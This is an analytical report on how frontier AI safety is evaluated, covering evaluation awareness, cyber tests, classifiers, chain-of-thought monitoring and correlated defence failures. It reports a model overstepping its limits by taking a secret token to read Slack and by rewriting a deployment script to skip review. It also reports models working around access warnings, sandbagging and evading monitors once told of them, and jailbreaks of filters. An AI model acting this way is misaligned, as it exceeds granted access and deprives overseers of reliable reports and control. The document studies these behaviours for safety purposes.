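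Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained remarks about an evaluation, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

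Rates of evaluation awareness fall, though not to zero, when the tests use real work. OpenAI replayed tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and found evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In the original work, done by several models, the rate was 0.76%. Astra, the newer model, mentioned being tested more than three times as often as Sol.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it mentions a test, and mentions one as often as Astra did in Apollo's "xhigh" runs. Only 58.9% of the trials would then be informative about ordinary use, so 10,000 clean trials would count as 5,890, and the upper bound from the rule of three would rise from 3 to about 5 failures in 10,000. That correction is small, but the problem is serious if a model recognises most tests without saying so, because almost none of the trials may then be informative and nobody can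 calculate the bound.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its environment is simulated may be careless in ways it would avoid in real work. In AISI's test with the accidental internet access, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. But a model that attacks only what it believes is fake is still dangerous if it is sometimes mistaken, and AISI noted that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped.

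### When a capability result is read as product risk

The reverse mistake is to treat a result from an unprotected model as the risk of the released product. This mistake is easy to make with the latest cyber test from the AI Security Institute (AISI), because the result was so dramatic. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on three OpenAI models in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no weak path deliberately included for models to find.

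Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division by recovering a particular scrambled password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this objective. To reach it, the two Astra models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools.

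| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

This is about as strong as test evidence of capability can be. Twelve successes out of twelve put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78% under the same conditions. The result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

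Those conditions differed from the released product's in several ways. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off and warned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside.

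The missing defenders matter because a real intruder has to avoid detection for hours. Irregular measured evasion separately and found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Zero Energy tested those skills but not evasion, so it can't show how often Astra would succeed against a company with an alert security team.

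OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the company told *The Guardian* it had then launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. This is a good answer to a claim that any customer can break into a hardened network for $168. It doesn't establish how well the safeguards work, which the Zero Energy test was not meant to measure. It also applies less to approved security professionals, because they receive a version with fewer refusals that is closer to the one AISI tested.

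The result can also understate what the unprotected models could do. AISI described it as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human guiding the model could all improve performance. The released product, however, may be much less dangerous than the test suggests. Estimating its risk requires further evidence about who will try to misuse it, how often the safeguards stop them and how well their targets defend themselves.

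News coverage can widen the gap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, explains that the safeguards were off, but the headline omits this. The headline also uses the time of the fastest of the twelve runs, five hours and 18 minutes, instead of the median.

### Tests built from real usage

Developers can answer many of these criticisms by building tests from what people ask their systems to do, as OpenAI did when it replayed Codex tasks. The company selected 54,218 past tasks from its own staff in which the agent had used at least one tool. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn, with the same supporting software that staff use. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's workspace.

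OpenAI paired original runs with Astra's simulated runs and asked GPT-5.6 Sol which run in each pair was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so this one was good but detectable.

A monitor then graded the new turns from 0 to 4 for misaligned behavior. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment script to get past a rule against releasing unreviewed code.

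Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. Astra's count is compatible with a true rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of about one in 18,000 such tasks. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown signs of evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so visible awareness does not explain its advantage. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

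The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use, because outside customers work differently. Replaying only the last turn may miss problems that build up when a new model handles a long task from the beginning. Past traffic also contains few of the attacks that people will invent for the next model.

The best test of such a method is to compare its predictions with what actually happens. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has published part of that comparison in the GPT-5.6 card. It took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the same model regenerate the last answer, and compared how often the simulated and original answers broke OpenAI's content rules. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 12 or about 8. The errors were larger for rarer violations, though most were small enough to be due to chance.

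This check shows that the replay is faithful when the model stays the same, but not that OpenAI can predict a new model's behavior before release. The company made such predictions for GPT-5.5, but it later changed its method so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It says its separate research found such forecasts imperfect but highly correlated with what happened after release. The GPT-5.6 card contains new predictions that OpenAI could check, including a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

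### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a replay of 54,000 tasks is small compared with the traffic of a popular product. Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. They start from the fact that a pass discards information, because a model that refuses a request once might comply one time in a thousand if the user kept repeating it. They call this chance of compliance the request's elicitation probability.

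Low probabilities add up. If requests 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the result is about 63%, although no single request looks dangerous.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample will contain requests with even higher ones. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each test request and extrapolate from the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They expect −ln Q(n) to follow a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They base this on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.

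Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% each have a success chance of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. If Q is the minimum chance in each group, −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 50. The developer therefore has reason to expect much worse after release than the chance of about 1 in 1,000 that was the worst seen in the test.

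To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for information on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked those forecasts against held-out samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

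A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but such an estimate is still far more informative than a result of zero alone. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it took little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. Their predictions of when the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

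In all these comparisons, the "deployment" was a larger batch of requests from the same source as the test, at most about a thousand times the test's size. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kinds of requests change. They suggest drawing test requests from past traffic or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users. But attackers who adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers would still produce requests that neither source contains.

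## What a runtime filter can support

No test set contains the prompts that attackers will invent after release, but a runtime filter can act on each prompt as it arrives. It can stop an attack that nobody foresaw if it recognises the content as harmful. A good filter therefore supports the claim that certain harmful outputs seldom reach users, but it gives much less support to claims about the model behind it.

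### From written rules to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. A constitution about chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes example requests and answers for both categories. Software translates and rewords these examples so that the filter learns to recognise the content however people phrase it. The developer trains the filter, itself a language model, on the labelled examples and a large pool of harmless requests, which keep it from blocking everything.

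The trained filter scores each text by estimating the probability that it is harmful. An output filter updates the score with every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

A filter's catch rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a developer who wants more catches without more false alarms needs a better classifier. Sharma and colleagues first capped false alarms, for example at an increase of 0.5 percentage points on a set of real multi-turn conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps.

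The share of harmful requests a filter blocks means little alone, because a filter that blocks everything scores 100%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) therefore subtracts the share of harmless requests blocked. On ordinary harmless requests, the difference was 87 points for one text filter and 80 for another. When the harmless requests were deliberately difficult, the first filter's difference fell to 22 points, while the second's fell only to 71. A developer who tested only on ordinary harmless requests would think the two filters were about equally good.

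### One hundred dangerous requests in 100 million

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous | 95 | 5 |
| 99,999,900 harmless | about 500,000 | about 99.5 million |

The filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, but only about one in 5,300 of its flags is correct, because only one request in a million is dangerous. A flag is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by 190, which is the catch rate (0.95) divided by the false-alarm rate (0.005).

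This figure limits what the provider can reasonably do with a flag. Refusing one request is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, but banning every flagged account would punish thousands of innocent people for each attacker. Staff who spent a minute on each flag would need more than 8,000 hours to find the 95 real cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more than raising the catch rate, because about one flag in 530 would then be correct.

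The five misses matter most for safety, and five is an optimistic figure because it holds only if real attackers' requests resemble the test requests and attackers give up when refused.

### Anthropic's classifiers, from prototype to product

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their filter in different ways. The first, a prototype, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for each report. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial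 product.

The second version had a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and a smaller model, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the filter and under 5% succeeded with it. The filter raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, although it refused harmless chemistry questions more often. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

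These results come from different configurations, though people often quote them together. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused almost half of all traffic, while the version practical to run faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty, whereas the 2025 paper reports none.

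*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. To save compute, it uses a cascade in which a very lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first classifier passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1%.

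Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google cascade with two thresholds, in which a classifier that needs more compute handles inputs whose scores fall between them. OpenAI's first classifier only checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the content breaks the rules. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that includes a survey of such systems, points out that each way of saving compute has a drawback. In a cascade, the better classifier never receives what the first one misses, so the system's catch rate cannot exceed that of its first stage.

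Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's new system over some 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The rate per attempt was almost four times lower, which favours the new system but is not conclusive. If the new system were no better than the old one and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none. Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses that more determined people find. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

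By mid-2026 Anthropic was setting its filters much more cautiously. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin", and it blocked almost all biology questions. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without switching to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around part of the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and attackers can try others.

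In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained that classifier as well. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content but gives no catch rate, so readers can measure the gain in convenience but not any loss of protection.

The testing organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on biology requests with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. These figures combine the filter with the model's own refusals, so they measure the product as a whole and not how much each contributed.

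### From filtered output to a safe model

Little harmful output may reach users because the model is safe, because few people asked for anything harmful, or because the filter stopped the answers, so a small amount of harmful output is not enough to show that the model is safe.

With the filter on, almost nobody using the product could tell a model that willingly answers every dangerous request from one that refuses them all. In the example of 100 million requests, users would receive five harmful answers from the first model and none from the second. An outsider checking answers at random would need to check about 45 million of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

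When Anthropic tested its 2025 filter, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its normal refusal training. Adding the filter reduced that figure to under 5% without changing the model. The experiment showed that the filter worked, but it is also good evidence against inferring that a model resists jailbreaks because few succeed against the filtered system.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the parts separately on a sample of their red-teamers' prompts:

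| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| With an input filter added | 2% |
| With input and output filters added | 0.5% |

Refusal training accounted for only about two percentage points of the reduction on these prompts. Newer models resist jailbreaks much better, as Astra's refusal rates show, but developers learned that by testing them without their filters.

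A filter gives even less support for the further claim that "we understand the model." To build a filter, a developer needs to know which content to block, but not why the model would produce it. The August update to Fable 5 changed how the product answered many biology questions because Anthropic changed the classifier, not because it had learned something new about Fable 5. Blocked conversations can teach a developer about a model or become training data for the next one, but only if the developer studies them.

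### Evidence that a filter hides

A filter also removes some of the evidence that might correct the mistake. If a model often produces dangerous material and an output filter catches it, users and outside researchers see only the answers that got through. The developer may have the blocked answers in its logs, although promises to customers about data retention can limit this. OpenAI says such promises are one reason it cannot always give a detailed explanation when its monitoring stops a conversation.

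An input filter hides more of the guarded model's behavior. When the filter sends a request to another model, the guarded model never writes an answer, so the logs don't contain one either. To find out what the guarded model would have done, the developer has to rerun the request without the filter.

Outsiders are in a worse position if they do not know a filter is there. Fable 5 was released with limits on its help with developing frontier language models, and it did not tell users when those limits applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but they would disproportionately affect AI researchers, the people most likely to be testing the model. A researcher who got a poor answer could have mistaken the effect of the limits for a weakness in the model.

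Anthropic kept the safeguard secret, according to its explanation quoted in Willison (2026), because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. Within days Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the limits visible, while warning that users might see more false alarms. The original reasoning was sound about protection, since attackers do learn from refusals, but Anthropic did not account for what other users learn from them.

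### What would count as understanding

Understanding a model here means being able to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested, including when the filter is off. Developers can work towards this in several ways.

Propensity evaluations are the most developed. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether an agent accepts a second model's refusal to let it run a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a related test, the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after finishing Astra's training and ran them without the product's safeguards, so the results describe the model itself.

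The results show a real improvement between models, but one result is a poor predictor of another, because a model that never defied a reviewer still worked around about one warning in five. Astra's evaluation awareness is another reason to doubt how much these results predict.

An alignment audit is more open-ended. The auditors look for unintended goals or behavior without knowing what they will find, and may examine training data and transcripts as well as test results. This could reveal problems that no propensity evaluation was written to detect. OpenAI has started to test whether models can do this work. In six tasks from one of its evaluations, a model must rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training setups from real experiments, with no hint about what to look for. But human researchers had already found all of these problems, so success would not show how many problems remain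 unfound. A clean audit would not show this either, and nobody can apply the rule of three to it because there is no count of independent trials.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, tries to get past behavior altogether. One of its tools is already part of Anthropic's filter. The cheap first classifier in the cascade is a linear probe, which reads the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. If a is the list of activations, the probe computes

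score = σ(w · a + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed a, the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, their best probe let through about 1.4%.

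The probe's success shows that the model's activations carry information about whether an exchange is harmful. Anthropic compares this to reading Claude's "gut intuitions", which suggests more than the result establishes. The probe predicts a label that the developers chose. It doesn't show what the model will do with the information, and a filter is useful precisely when the activations indicate harm and the model answers anyway. The findings also don't transfer easily between models. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

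### Containing what nobody understands

A developer can accept all of this and still argue that it never needed to understand the model. A circuit breaker protects a house from a faulty kettle even if the electrician who installed it knows nothing about kettles. Engineers routinely build safeguards for components they cannot fully predict. Hawkins and colleagues' hardware backup, for example, protects against failures in software that nobody can show to be reliable.

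This is a strong reply when the concern is misuse by outsiders. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Its case for releasing the model depends on keeping that help from people who would misuse it, and very little on the model's character.

A runtime filter can be useful even if it lets some harmful answers through. Sharma and colleagues consider a weapon that takes many steps to make, and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful red-teamer achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology, where it worries less about a single bad answer than about repeated, tailored help. But the steps may not be independent, because a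 universal jailbreak that works at one step will probably work at the next. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks. An attacker can also get some of the missing answers from books or other models.

Filters are also quick to repair. Anthropic had a new classifier for the Amazon technique less than three weeks after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of that technique. Retraining the model would probably have taken longer and had less predictable side effects.

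The defence depends on every request passing through the container, and on the danger coming from the person who sends it. Stolen or openly published weights break the first condition. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the filter, including any probe, since a probe is separate software that reads the activations. The developer therefore has to rely on preventing theft and on whatever protection training left in the weights. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra partly for this reason. Internal use can also break the first condition if staff and automated research systems reach the model by routes that skip the product's filters.

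A model's own unauthorised actions break the second condition. When Astra read Slack messages with a token it had taken, a filter for attack requests would not have flagged the user's prompt, because the user never asked for the harmful action. The same command might have been fine with permission. The comparison with a circuit breaker also fails here, because a model may be able to locate a filter and work around it, which an electrical appliance cannot do with a breaker.

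OpenAI accepts that this needs a different protection. It treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate risks, and it monitors agents to address the second. The monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitoring intervenes.

### When the protection depends on the model's reasoning

Part of that monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Like containment, chain-of-thought monitoring can stop an agent without anyone understanding how the model works inside, but only if the written reasoning is informative about what the model is doing. To show that it is, the developer needs evidence about the model, the kind that containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

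In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this evidence had got worse. It gave monitors the chain of thought, the actions, or the full record of each run, and scored them with a measure that rewards catching misbehavior and penalizes false alarms. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the reasoning that would have revealed the misbehavior. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but partly because, in one test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra hid them less skillfully.

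Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following odd rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

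Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve problems that take under four minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate Astra's figure.

How much this weakens protection depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a bait target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none during some successful attacks. A monitor that read only the chain of thought had caught every attack when Astra did not know about it, but missed some once Astra knew. A monitor that read the full record still caught every attack, because breaking into a server is incriminating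 whatever the model writes.

Sandbagging is hard to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also covers the model's actions, caught almost none from either model. Undetected sandbagging also weakens inability arguments, which rely on poor test results to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

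OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during a coding job, a monitor with the full record detected it every time. Harm that requires long deliberation should therefore remain visible for now, although the range of tasks that Astra can do without deliberating has grown. Most of the evasion happened because testers asked for it, so it is evidence of an ability more than a tendency.

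The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra's design lets part of its reasoning happen outside natural language, and noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticized the original reporting for causing undue alarm. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it was still looking for the cause. There is less dispute that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is becoming less reliable. TNW (2026) reports that about forty researchers, some from OpenAI, called such monitoring a fragile opportunity in July 2025. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, quotes Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

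OpenAI responds that the main protection against unauthorised actions is the model's alignment, for which it writes "there is no substitute". It says monitoring was meant to provide visibility and an extra layer of protection. On this view, Astra was fit to release because it is better aligned than Sol, even though it is harder to monitor.

That is a reasonable order of priorities, and it makes the safety argument rely more on evidence about the model. Some of that evidence depends on the chain of thought too. In the replay of Codex tasks, where Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol, OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the models' reasoning. If Astra writes down less incriminating reasoning, part of the drop could come from misalignment that the monitor could no longer see. That is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better on tests that grade actions,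 such as the one with the refused command. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

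## When several protections are counted together

Because every filter misses something, developers seldom rely on one. Defence in depth means using several protections against the same harm, so that people stay safe when one fails. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's protections against malicious users this way. Access rules should keep out people likely to misuse the model, and the model should refuse harmful requests. If it doesn't, monitoring should catch the user before the harm grows too large.

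### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose filters A and B each miss 5% of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. If they fail independently, both will miss 0.25% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.05). A third independent filter with the same miss rate would reduce that to 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

Filters A and B are independent only if B catches 95% of the harmful requests that got past A, just as it catches 95% of harmful requests in general. This is a strong assumption, because the requests that got past A are probably the best disguised.

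Miss rates can't be multiplied in a cascade, where a request gets through if either filter misses it. If each filter independently misses 5% of harmful requests, 9.75% get through, compared with 5% for one filter alone.

### Why hard cases defeat it

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled how N-version programming performs when some cases are harder than others. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. The model applies equally well to filters.

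Let θ be the chance that a filter, picked at random from all those a developer might have built, misses a particular request. Two filters picked separately both miss that request with probability θ². Averaged over all harmful requests, this gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplication gives E[θ]². Because the variance of θ is never negative, the true rate is never below this product, and it equals the product only if every request is equally hard.

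For example, suppose that filters never miss 90% of harmful requests and miss the other 10% half the time. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Both miss a hard request a quarter of the time, so together they miss 2.5% of all harmful requests, ten times the predicted rate. The error grows with every filter added:

| Filters | Multiplication predicts | True joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
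| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.31% |

Extra filters still help here, but far less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Attackers can raise the miss rate by learning which requests are hard to catch and sending only those. Two filters then miss 25% of the requests.

A low failure rate doesn't make it safe to assume independence. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable but had no data to confirm. Under independence, five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, but their model required seventeen.

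A single event can also disable several layers, as when a server fault takes down two filters. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a small common cause can dominate the joint failure rate. If a common cause defeats both filters 1% of the time, and each otherwise misses 5% independently, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%. Most of that comes from the common cause. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, includes a proof that adding layers cannot guarantee a rate below the common cause's share. It lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons layers fail together.

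### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

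The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply joint failures on only about 126 inputs.

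The programmers made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue at a computer's limited precision. More than one overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one small application, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. A recent repetition supports both their finding and their caution. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures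 from 387 to 131.

### When a model watches its relative

Language models have even more in common than students do, since companies train them on overlapping text and often build several from the same base. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

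This matters when a developer uses one of its models to monitor another. Suppose a coding agent wrongly concludes that a request to fix a script also permits it to skip a security review. A monitor built on a sister model may interpret the request in the same way and raise no alarm. Results on multiple-choice questions are only indirect evidence that monitors will fail like this, because answering such questions is a different task from spotting a forbidden action.

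*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested protections that approve or block an agent's actions before they run. Two judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

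Choosing a monitor from another company helps less than one might hope. Yang found no clear advantage for pairs of judges from different vendors when the records showed exactly which models had answered. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two overseers accept the same false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

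Here p₁ and p₂ are the overseers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The researchers used linear probes on 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The share varied far more from pair to pair, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer may gain more by choosing an accurate monitor than an unrelated one.

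Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. Still, differences in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

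### Evidence counted as a layer

A clean capability evaluation fails the removal test, so it shouldn't be counted as a layer alongside trained refusals, a filter and monitoring. If a developer counts it anyway and multiplies its error rate by the filter's, the result is easy to misread.

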